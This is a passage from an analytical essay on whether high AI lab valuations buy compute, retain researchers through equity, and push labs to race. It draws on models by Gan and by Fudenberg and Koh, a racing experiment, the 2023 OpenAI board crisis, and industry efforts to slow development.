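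Labs use much of their compute to develop models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $9 billion on compute. Kahn puts its total cost of serving paying customers at $2.4 billion. Even if all of that was compute, nearly three-quarters of the compute spending went to other uses, mainly research and training. Anthropic presumably expected that spending less would have produced worse models.

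Google gave a similar account of its progress in October 2026. The news site Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend on an internal index of capability, and credited more compute and more organisational investment. The company did not separate the two, so it is unclear how much was due to compute. This is evidence that compute improves models, but Google could pay for its chips from advertising profits, so it does not show that a lab needs a high valuation to get compute.

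### What happens if valuations fall

By the time of its November listing, Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, payments average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year in October 2026, so revenue needs to keep growing.

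Anthropic's customers have promised far less. Kahn reports that in June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come and was offering discounts to customers who would commit to minimum spending for several years.

If Anthropic's share price fell but its revenue held up, it could carry on for some time. Suppose its revenue also halved, to about $40 billion a year. The compute bill would then exceed revenue by about $30 billion in the first year and about $77 billion a year after that. The $130 billion Anthropic held in June 2026 would cover the gap for a little over two years. This estimate leaves out wages and other costs, which would shorten that time. It also leaves out the money from its listing and any savings from cancelling the SpaceX contracts, which would lengthen it.

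Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a conference in December 2025 that the company bought compute based on a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes. This means he expected only about a one-in-ten chance of slower growth. Anthropic has signed most of its largest contracts since then, so the safety of the plan now depends on newer forecasts.

A lab would lose some of its outside funding when it most needed the money. Google could hold back its financing if Anthropic's revenue fell short, and Anthropic would miss the milestones for Amazon's financing if it stopped taking new capacity. Rijo explains that the interest on new Broadcom notes rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the contract. OpenAI faces a similar problem with AMD, because a general fall in AI stocks would put the remaining share-price targets out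 of reach and make AMD's chips more expensive.

In December 2025 the Bank of England warned that a fall in AI companies' share prices could also lead to losses on loans, because the companies were relying more on debt and on one another. A supplier that had borrowed to build data centres for a lab would still owe its lenders if the lab could not pay.

Falling valuations would probably affect labs more than rising ones do. A lab that already has enough money gains little extra compute from a higher valuation, while a lab that must sell shares to pay its bills may have to cut back when its valuation drops. OpenAI is more exposed to a drop than Anthropic because it relies more on investors' money and was still trying to complete a funding round in December.

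## Do higher valuations win and keep researchers?

AI labs pay their researchers partly in shares, so a higher valuation could help them hire and keep people even before it brings in any cash. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, an investor's essay from around mid-2025, argues that talent had replaced computing power as the bottleneck in AI. Anthropic's rush to secure short-term compute in 2026 suggests that chips were also still scarce.

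### How a rising share price pays staff

A lab usually offers a new researcher a grant with a set dollar value and converts it into shares at the current price. The number of shares then stays fixed, while their value moves with the price. The shares vest (become the researcher's property) in instalments, typically over four years. A researcher who leaves early keeps the vested shares and loses the rest.

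Suppose a researcher joins when the lab's shares cost $10 and gets a grant of $4 million, or 400,000 shares. A year later, 100,000 of them have vested and a new funding round triples the price to $30. The other 300,000 shares, which the researcher would lose by leaving, rise in value from $3 million to $9 million. A rival would have to offer about $9 million to replace them.

A colleague who joins after the round with the same $4 million grant gets only 133,333 shares.

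| Share price | Yearly vesting for the researcher who joined at $10 | Yearly vesting for the researcher who joined at $30 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 million | $0.33 million |
| $30 | $3 million | $1 million |
| $60 | $6 million | $2 million |

The two researchers may do the same job, but the first earns three times as much from shares at any price. Leaving costs a researcher more the further the share price has risen since they joined. A high price that has stopped rising gives recent hires little reason to stay, and if the price falls, rivals can poach them cheaply.

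A high valuation makes new grants cheaper for the lab's owners. Giving 1,000 people $4 million each in shares costs the owners 4% of a lab worth $100 billion, but only 1.3% of one worth $300 billion. Some companies set each year's stock pay in dollars and convert each instalment into shares at that day's price. The owners then keep the whole benefit of a rising price, so the prospect of a rise gives staff less reason to stay.

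Anthropic's valuation tripled in six months, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September. For someone who joined at the end of the company's first trading day to see it triple again, the valuation would have to reach about $5.25 trillion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts Apple's value slightly lower, at $5.12 trillion.

### What Anthropic's employees gained

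Anthropic's prospectus gives an idea of how much early employees made. It listed about 1.8 billion employee options to buy shares, at an average of $2.91 each, and 1.1 billion other share awards, according to Cameron (2026), *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At the offer price of $83, the options were worth about $144 billion and the other awards about $91 billion, an average of roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Employing someone at Anthropic costs more than $100,000 a month, according to Hale (2026), *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, so the average stake was worth about 35 years of employment costs.

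Few employees hold a stake close to the average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 people held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. If these were all current employees, the median stake was about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The options must be fairly old on the whole, because at the current number of shares, a price of $2.91 implies a company worth only about $50 billion.

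Many employees arrived much later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median employee had been there for about nine months. A company that doubles its staff in nine months has a median tenure of nine months even if nobody quits, so the estimate isn't evidence that people leave quickly. But it does imply that about half of the staff joined after Anthropic was worth $380 billion. Their shares had at most quadrupled in value by the listing, while the average option-holder could pay $2.91 for shares that investors were buying at $83.

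Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and Fore reports that another 35% becomes available after Anthropic announces its 2026 earnings. These limits do little to keep people, because someone who resigns normally gives up unvested shares but keeps the vested ones and can sell them later.

### Tender offers

Until a lab goes public, its employees can own valuable shares that they can't easily turn into cash. Labs address this through tender offers, in which employees sell some of their shares at a set price. These sales have become more important to technology workers as fewer companies go public (Fortune, 2024).

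OpenAI's employee share sale in October 2025 was its largest up to then. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, published by the private-share marketplace Augment, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock, an average of roughly $11 million each. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, so about an eighth of the sellers received about a third of the money.

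Outside investors paid for those shares, so the sale cost OpenAI no cash. But in 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. It could have spent that money on compute instead. The high valuation raised the price OpenAI paid for each share, so in this case it took cash out of the loop.

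### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

A tender offer also played a part in the dispute over the dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. OpenAI has since changed this arrangement. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

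At the time, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the $29 billion valuation from earlier that year. Employees reportedly expected to sell about $1 billion of stock, or $1.3 million each on average. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

Investors pressed the board to bring Altman back, but talks over the weekend failed. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power.

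On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and a Microsoft executive soon promised to match their pay. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who by then publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one. The share sale went ahead a few months later.

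The staff had a good financial reason to want Altman back. If most of them had left, their OpenAI shares would have been worth very little, and Microsoft's promise to match their pay would not have replaced the gain they had already made. They therefore stood to gain more by threatening to leave than by leaving. *Business Insider* later reported that many who signed the letter did not want to work for Microsoft.

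But the share sale can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, so around half the staff had joined within the year and would have had few vested shares to sell. Even if everyone who refused to sign was a newcomer, about four-fifths of the newcomers would still have signed. They did have unvested shares to protect, but they would have had to wait years for most of that money.

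The staff also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to their shares. Many of them liked Altman, and the board never gave them an example of what he had done wrong. They wanted to keep working together, and Microsoft's offer seemed to let them do so whatever happened. Refusing was also hard once most colleagues had signed. Toner said in 2024 that employees had come to believe the company would collapse without Altman, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him.

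The letter fits all of these explanations equally well, so it is poor evidence for choosing between them. The pending sale probably made the revolt larger and quicker, but employees might well have revolted without it. Microsoft's offer seems to have mattered at least as much, because it turned a protest into a threat that the board had to take seriously. The high valuation also meant that employees and investors would both lose money if the board held firm.

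It did not keep the leaders of the revolt for long. Sutskever left in May 2024, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had also signed, left that September. Each started a new lab.

### Meta's offers and the founders' labs

In 2025 Meta tried to recruit AI researchers by spending heavily. In June it agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI lab. It then approached researchers at rival labs. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

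The example above helps explain offers that large. A researcher who expected a lab's shares to triple would want about $12 million of Meta's slower-growing shares in exchange for $4 million of the lab's. A rising valuation therefore protects a lab by making its researchers more expensive to hire away, but only against rivals that can't afford the difference. Meta could afford it because of its advertising profits.

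Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who became the new lab's chief scientist. Others refused, and at least two recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would not match individual offers because that would be unfair to colleagues who were just as good. Meta's money clearly attracted some researchers, but it did not come from a high valuation of Meta's AI work, so the campaign is better evidence that pay attracts researchers than that valuations do.

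Investors in the two labs that Sutskever and Murati founded were paying almost entirely for the people. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised money at a $32 billion valuation in April 2025 without a product. Murati's Thinking Machines raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation that July, also before releasing a product. Sequoia Capital's essay lists both among the new labs that presented talent, rather than computing power, as their main advantage.

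Both labs lost co-founders despite their high valuations. Daniel Gross, co-founder and chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta within months of the $32 billion round. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, reportedly turned down a Meta package worth up to $1.5 billion, a figure Meta disputed, but joined the company in October 2025. Two other Thinking Machines co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Two months earlier, the lab had reportedly been seeking funding at a valuation of about $50 billion, so they left when their shares seemed likely to become much more valuable. When a lab's value depends mostly on a few people, each departure also lowers the value of the others' shares, which can lead to more departures.

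### Where researchers move

The venture capital firm SignalFire used employment records to measure moves between labs in its 2025 talent report. It compared how many recruits were still at each company two years after joining.

| Company | Recruits still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the other way round. OpenAI was then worth almost five times as much as Anthropic, so people were not simply moving to the lab with the higher valuation. DeepMind kept nearly as many of its recruits as Anthropic did, although it has no valuation of its own. But some of its British staff have contracts that stop them from joining a rival for months after they leave.

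Anthropic credits its mission with attracting researchers. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) quotes a blog post in which Amodei wrote that many recruits joined because of "some responsible or positive practice", and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Recruits have a reason to flatter their new employer, but the claim is plausible for the early staff at least. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they distrusted its approach to safety, and that most of the first employees came from the AI safety community.

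SignalFire's figures can't show whether people chose Anthropic for its mission or for money, because Anthropic had a lower valuation than OpenAI and more room to grow. Between the spring of 2025 and the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose about 28-fold, from $61.5 billion to $1.75 trillion, and OpenAI's about fourfold, from $300 billion to $1.25 trillion. An engineer who moved to Anthropic on principle in 2025 would also have made the better investment. A valuation can also attract researchers who have no interest in shares, because they care about how much compute they can use, and labs buy some of it with investors' money.

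The share of staff who join for the mission may also be smaller now that joining pays so well. Fore reports that Anthropic tries to make clear that money shouldn't be the main reason to join, which suggests that more than a few candidates come for it. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to preserve its safety-minded culture as it grew.

### When wealth lets people leave

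Research on ordinary companies suggests that equity delays departures more than it prevents them. *The Option to Quit*, a 2018 study of American companies by Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, found that fewer employees left in the years after a large grant of stock options to the whole staff. In the third year, departures rose by about as much as they had fallen in total, evidently because employees had waited for their options to vest.

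A listing can also lead people to leave. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Shai Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. It used stock market swings just after the filing, which affect whether a company goes ahead but have little to do with its research. Listing led skilled inventors to leave and made those who stayed less inventive, although the companies also attracted new inventors. *Going Entrepreneurial?* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie) found that the additional employees who left after a listing went to start-ups, probably because their new wealth let them take the risk.

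Palazzolo raised the same possibility in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day Anthropic listed. Two weeks of trading is too short a period to tell, especially as employees could sell only a tenth of their stock at first. If Anthropic follows the usual pattern, departures should rise after the 2026 earnings, when staff can sell more, and be most common among early employees, whose large grants have mostly vested.

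A lab's high valuation can even enrich people who left to start a competitor. Fortune noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, seemed eligible to sell any shares they still owned through OpenAI's tender offer of late 2024. Anthropic declined to say whether any of its employees took part.

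## Do higher valuations make labs race harder?

A high valuation gives a lab money and helps it hire, and the lab could use these advantages to go faster or to take more time. If investors value a lab at $1 trillion because they expect the winner of the AI race to earn enormous profits, coming second would be very costly, so the lab has reason to hurry. But the lab could also lose that $1 trillion if its own model or a rival's causes a catastrophe, and it may have enough cash to delay a release by six months.

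*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists race dynamics among the factors that worsen every kind of AI risk, because labs under pressure may release systems before testing them adequately. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives an early formal version of this argument. In this model, each team decides once how much safety to sacrifice, and the value of finishing first can lead teams to sacrifice more.

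### A race between three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both the prize for winning and the loss from a catastrophe. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their compute among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and each lab chooses its share for capabilities research once.

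In the model, halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22. Compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each stage.

The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11% probability of catastrophe. Using a more capable model raises the hazard, as does training a new one whose behaviour nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both risks. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each stage with more knowledge, but spends longer there. With Gan's numbers, slowing down reduces the total risk because the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure.

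Each lab tries to maximise

(probability of no catastrophe) × (discount for arriving later) × (B + p × Π)

where B is the value that the lab has whether or not it wins, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. A head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55% instead of a third.

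Two forces make the labs go faster than they would choose to as a group. The first is the contest, in which a lab that arrives earlier improves its chance of winning at its rivals' expense. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this, because some lab gets the prize anyway. The second is the hazard externality, in which the danger one lab adds threatens the value of all three, but that lab counts only its own loss.

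Gan expresses both forces through the reduction in cumulative hazard that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay:

racing labs: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

common rule: r

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start matters, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB). With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 1/2, racing labs demand a reduction of 8.25 percentage points a month. If a common rule sets one research share for all three, 0.25 points a month is enough. The table shows what happens when one or both forces disappear. The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share in the same row.

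| | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the gap between 75% and 6% depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability by 63 of the 69 points, or 91% of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds needs a third as much reward to accept it. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders, or 44% when Gan assumes a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%.

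Few governments or companies would accept a rule that took almost six years. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 47%.

### Which part of a valuation rewards speed

If every lab's valuation doubles because B and Π both double, every payoff in the model also doubles, whatever the labs do. The bigger prize and the bigger loss cancel out, so the labs make the same choices as before. The formula for racing labs contains the prize's share of the total but not the total itself. Gan does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the payoffs.

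They no longer cancel out if only one part of the valuation grows. Suppose each lab's stake is worth $1 trillion, consisting of $500 billion that it keeps in any case and a one-in-three chance of a $1.5 trillion prize. The stake could double to $2 trillion in several ways. The dollar amounts below are illustrative, but the research shares and probabilities are Gan's.

| Each lab's stake | Value kept in any case | Prize | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
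|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 50% | 75% |
| $2 trillion, both parts double | $1 trillion | $3 trillion | 50% | 75% |
| $2 trillion, only the prize grows | $0.5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | 95% | 81% |
| $2 trillion, only the secure value grows | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 8% | 49% |

A higher valuation makes labs race harder if it comes mostly from the hope of beating rivals, but slows them down if it comes mostly from business they would keep even if rivals beat them.

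The cancellation also depends on two things the model leaves out. Gan's labs already have the compute, so research takes time and carries risk but requires no further spending. If going faster also cost money, a higher payoff of either kind would justify spending more on speed. Managers could also lose things that don't grow with the share price, including their own lives. The more money is at stake, the less these would weigh in a purely financial calculation. Both omissions suggest that a general rise in valuations adds some pressure to race, though probably much less than a rise in the prize alone.

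Nobody can observe how investors divide a lab's value between the two parts, but Peterson's estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's required revenue give a rough indication. Under the demanding assumptions, the two labs would have to take more than half of the market, and much of their value would therefore depend on winning. Under the generous assumptions, several labs could succeed at once.

Anthropic's listing allows a better test. If its shares usually fall when OpenAI releases a strong model, investors probably think the two labs are competing for the same profits. If the shares usually rise, investors probably care more about how large the whole market will be. Anthropic's shares have not traded long enough to tell.

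### How much Gan's result depends on assumptions

Gan estimated none of the main numbers from the labs' behaviour. The 18 months and the 75% probability come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% research share, the 5% safety share, the prize's share of the stakes and the discount rate are assumptions. Gan then set κ to the value that makes the labs race at 50%. The contest therefore accounts for whatever discounting and the hazard externality don't explain, and its size isn't evidence that a head start is worth that much.

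For example, Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month is about 3% a year, while Peterson valued the labs using rates of 10% to 15% a year. At 15%, discounting and the hazard externality would account for 3.75 of the 8.25 points instead of 0.75, so the contest would have to account for only 4.5 points instead of 7.5.

The assumed danger matters even more. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push the labs past a 50% research share even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average scenario. Still, labs with similar views could race simply because they see little reason to wait, and a lower valuation would do little to slow them.

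### When labs can respond to each other

In Gan's model, labs choose their speed once. Real labs can watch their rivals and adjust their speed, which might let them restrain each other without a formal rule.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' maximum speed of 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability advances.

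The outcome depends on the hazard that racing would create:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep pacing each other along the safety threshold, and racing is an equilibrium;
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so either can last once both firms expect it;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where the hazard is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. Both firms would do better if both paced. But if the leader expects its rival to race regardless, it earns 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races. The difference is only 1.5%, which suggests that a small change in the firms' expectations of each other could matter more than a large change in their valuations.

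In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as in Gan's, multiplying both firms' profits by the same number changes nothing. But if rivalry over profits increases, with β rising from 1 to 1.5, each firm loses more when the other advances, and the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if the hazard is constant above the threshold. Pacing becomes possible at lower levels of danger because two firms that race together cancel out more of each other's gains. A greater reward for beating rivals can therefore give labs more reason to cooperate, whereas in Gan's model it makes them go faster. Racing still remains an equilibrium over the same range as before.

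Cooperation requires each lab to see what the other is doing. Labs use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice a breakthrough for months. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because a lab that stops cooperating can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

A valuation can be high because investors are patient and accept a low discount rate, rather than because they expect faster growth. If a lab's managers are equally patient, they have less reason to hurry in both models.

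### What the money does to the race

A valuation affects the race through both the money it brings in and the reward it represents. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. In the model, giving every firm more resources, such as extra funding, always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI in markets below that size, but they race even in larger markets, where they expect to lose from it.

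High valuations can also add competitors by making it easy to start a lab, as they did for Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to put more of it into speed and raises the risk. In Gan's model, where each new lab brings its own compute, labs put 11% of their compute into research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and the maximum of 95% when there are four. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. These figures assume that the danger from each lab shrinks as the number of labs grows. If that danger stays the same, each lab may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

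A high valuation makes a lab richer, but it may also make the lab less free to delay releases, because it lets the lab take on larger contracts. None of these models includes this effect. Suppliers would probably not have accepted compute commitments as large as Anthropic's from a lab with a low valuation. Anthropic owes many of the payments whether or not it releases anything new, but most of its revenue comes from its newest AI models. A lab in this position could cover a short delay with its cash, but during a long one it would lose the revenue it needs to pay its suppliers.

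### An experiment on racing

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a simple race and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a participant forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew when it would stop.

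*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game to study language models, explains that the participant who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, which is split if there is a tie. But choosing Unsafe more often increases a participant's own risk of a setback that wipes out their entire payoff. In the original experiment, the maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

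Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions. They expected that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. The odds of an Unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one, so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time.

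The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both participants had just played Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis and a fifth in another. Only the first estimate was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 for the second). When participants had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated odds rose slightly with a larger lead. These analyses were exploratory, so another experiment would have to confirm the results.

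The experiment always used a prize of 100, so it cannot show whether a larger prize makes people race harder. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The result about copying is still relevant because it suggests that if a high valuation led one lab to cut its testing short, its rivals might do the same even if their own valuations had not changed. This effect is almost absent from Gan's baseline model, where a small change in one lab's speed does not change its rivals' best choice.

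### Google after the Bard demonstration

Real companies have also raced while investors watched. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. After Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell by almost 8% in a day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

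Google went on to open Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, and in April it announced that it would merge its two main AI research groups. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reported that one employee who tested Bard before the launch had called it a "pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard was not ready. The manager said that senior leaders had decided to go ahead with a limited launch.

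Competition from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, rather than the fall in Google's share price, evidently set the schedule for Bard's release. When Google announced Bard, two days before the fall, it had already promised to make it widely available within weeks. Investors may also have been reacting to the error as much as to the fear that Google was behind, which would have been a reason to test Bard more carefully. At most, the episode is evidence that a large fall in value did not make Google slow down. Google had advertising profits, so it did not need to win investors back to keep going.

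### Anthropic's position on pausing alone

Anthropic has been more explicit about how its rivals affect its decisions. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, reports that the company removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argues that a lab that pauses alone lets developers with weaker protections take the lead. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, largely agreed and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguards.

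Anthropic had also raised its $30 billion round that month. The timing is poor evidence that the valuation caused the change, because Anthropic would have faced the same competitors even if it had been poorer. But it does count against the idea that wealth lets a lab wait, since Anthropic had more money than ever before and still did not think it could pause by itself.

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 takes a similar position. According to Mowshowitz, the company was willing to host outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. A large part of its value would then come from Gan's prize. Yet the company also warned investors that its technology could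 pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies list even unlikely dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither statement reliably shows how likely Anthropic thinks the outcome is.

Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot make the company move faster by voting alone. Under the structure set out in its filing, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust generally chooses the majority of the board. The company also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose. If a high valuation pushes Anthropic to race, it probably does so through the company's need for money, chips and staff.

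Gan's model partly supports Anthropic's argument. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve. With Gan's numbers, the lab that cuts back sees its chance of winning the prize drop from a third to about 1%, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth even after counting the better odds of survival. All three labs are equally careful in the model, so it cannot be used to test the claim that the least careful would take over.

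### Attempts to slow down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that leaders of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

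A binding rule that slows all the labs could benefit their shareholders. In Gan's model, the rule more than triples the labs' combined expected payoff when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, because the labs are much more likely to survive. When that probability is 25%, the payoff rises by about a fifth. But if investors are less patient, and discount future payoffs at 15% a year instead of 3%, the same delay in the 25% case would leave the labs worse off than racing, although a shorter one might not. Investors who see little danger or want their money soon would therefore have reason to oppose a rule that more worried or patient investors should welcome.

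Competition law is an obstacle to labs agreeing to slow down, because courts usually treat an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as a harm to customers. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Gan's model supports treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or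 output, but it doesn't include prices, so it can't show that an exemption would be harmless to customers.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, set up internal teams to check that the controls work, hire independent auditors and have a board committee oversee the results. These commitments are voluntary, carry no penalties and do not address how fast the companies develop AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to form the teams and hire the auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

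Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from getting ahead. The Accord's audits could reduce the risk in other ways, for instance by leading labs to spend more on safety. They could also make a later agreement on speed easier to keep if the auditors checked how capable each lab's unreleased models were and shared the results with its rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes pacing fragile. The Accord does not require the companies to publish what the auditors find.

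## Do higher valuations raise or lower spending on safety?

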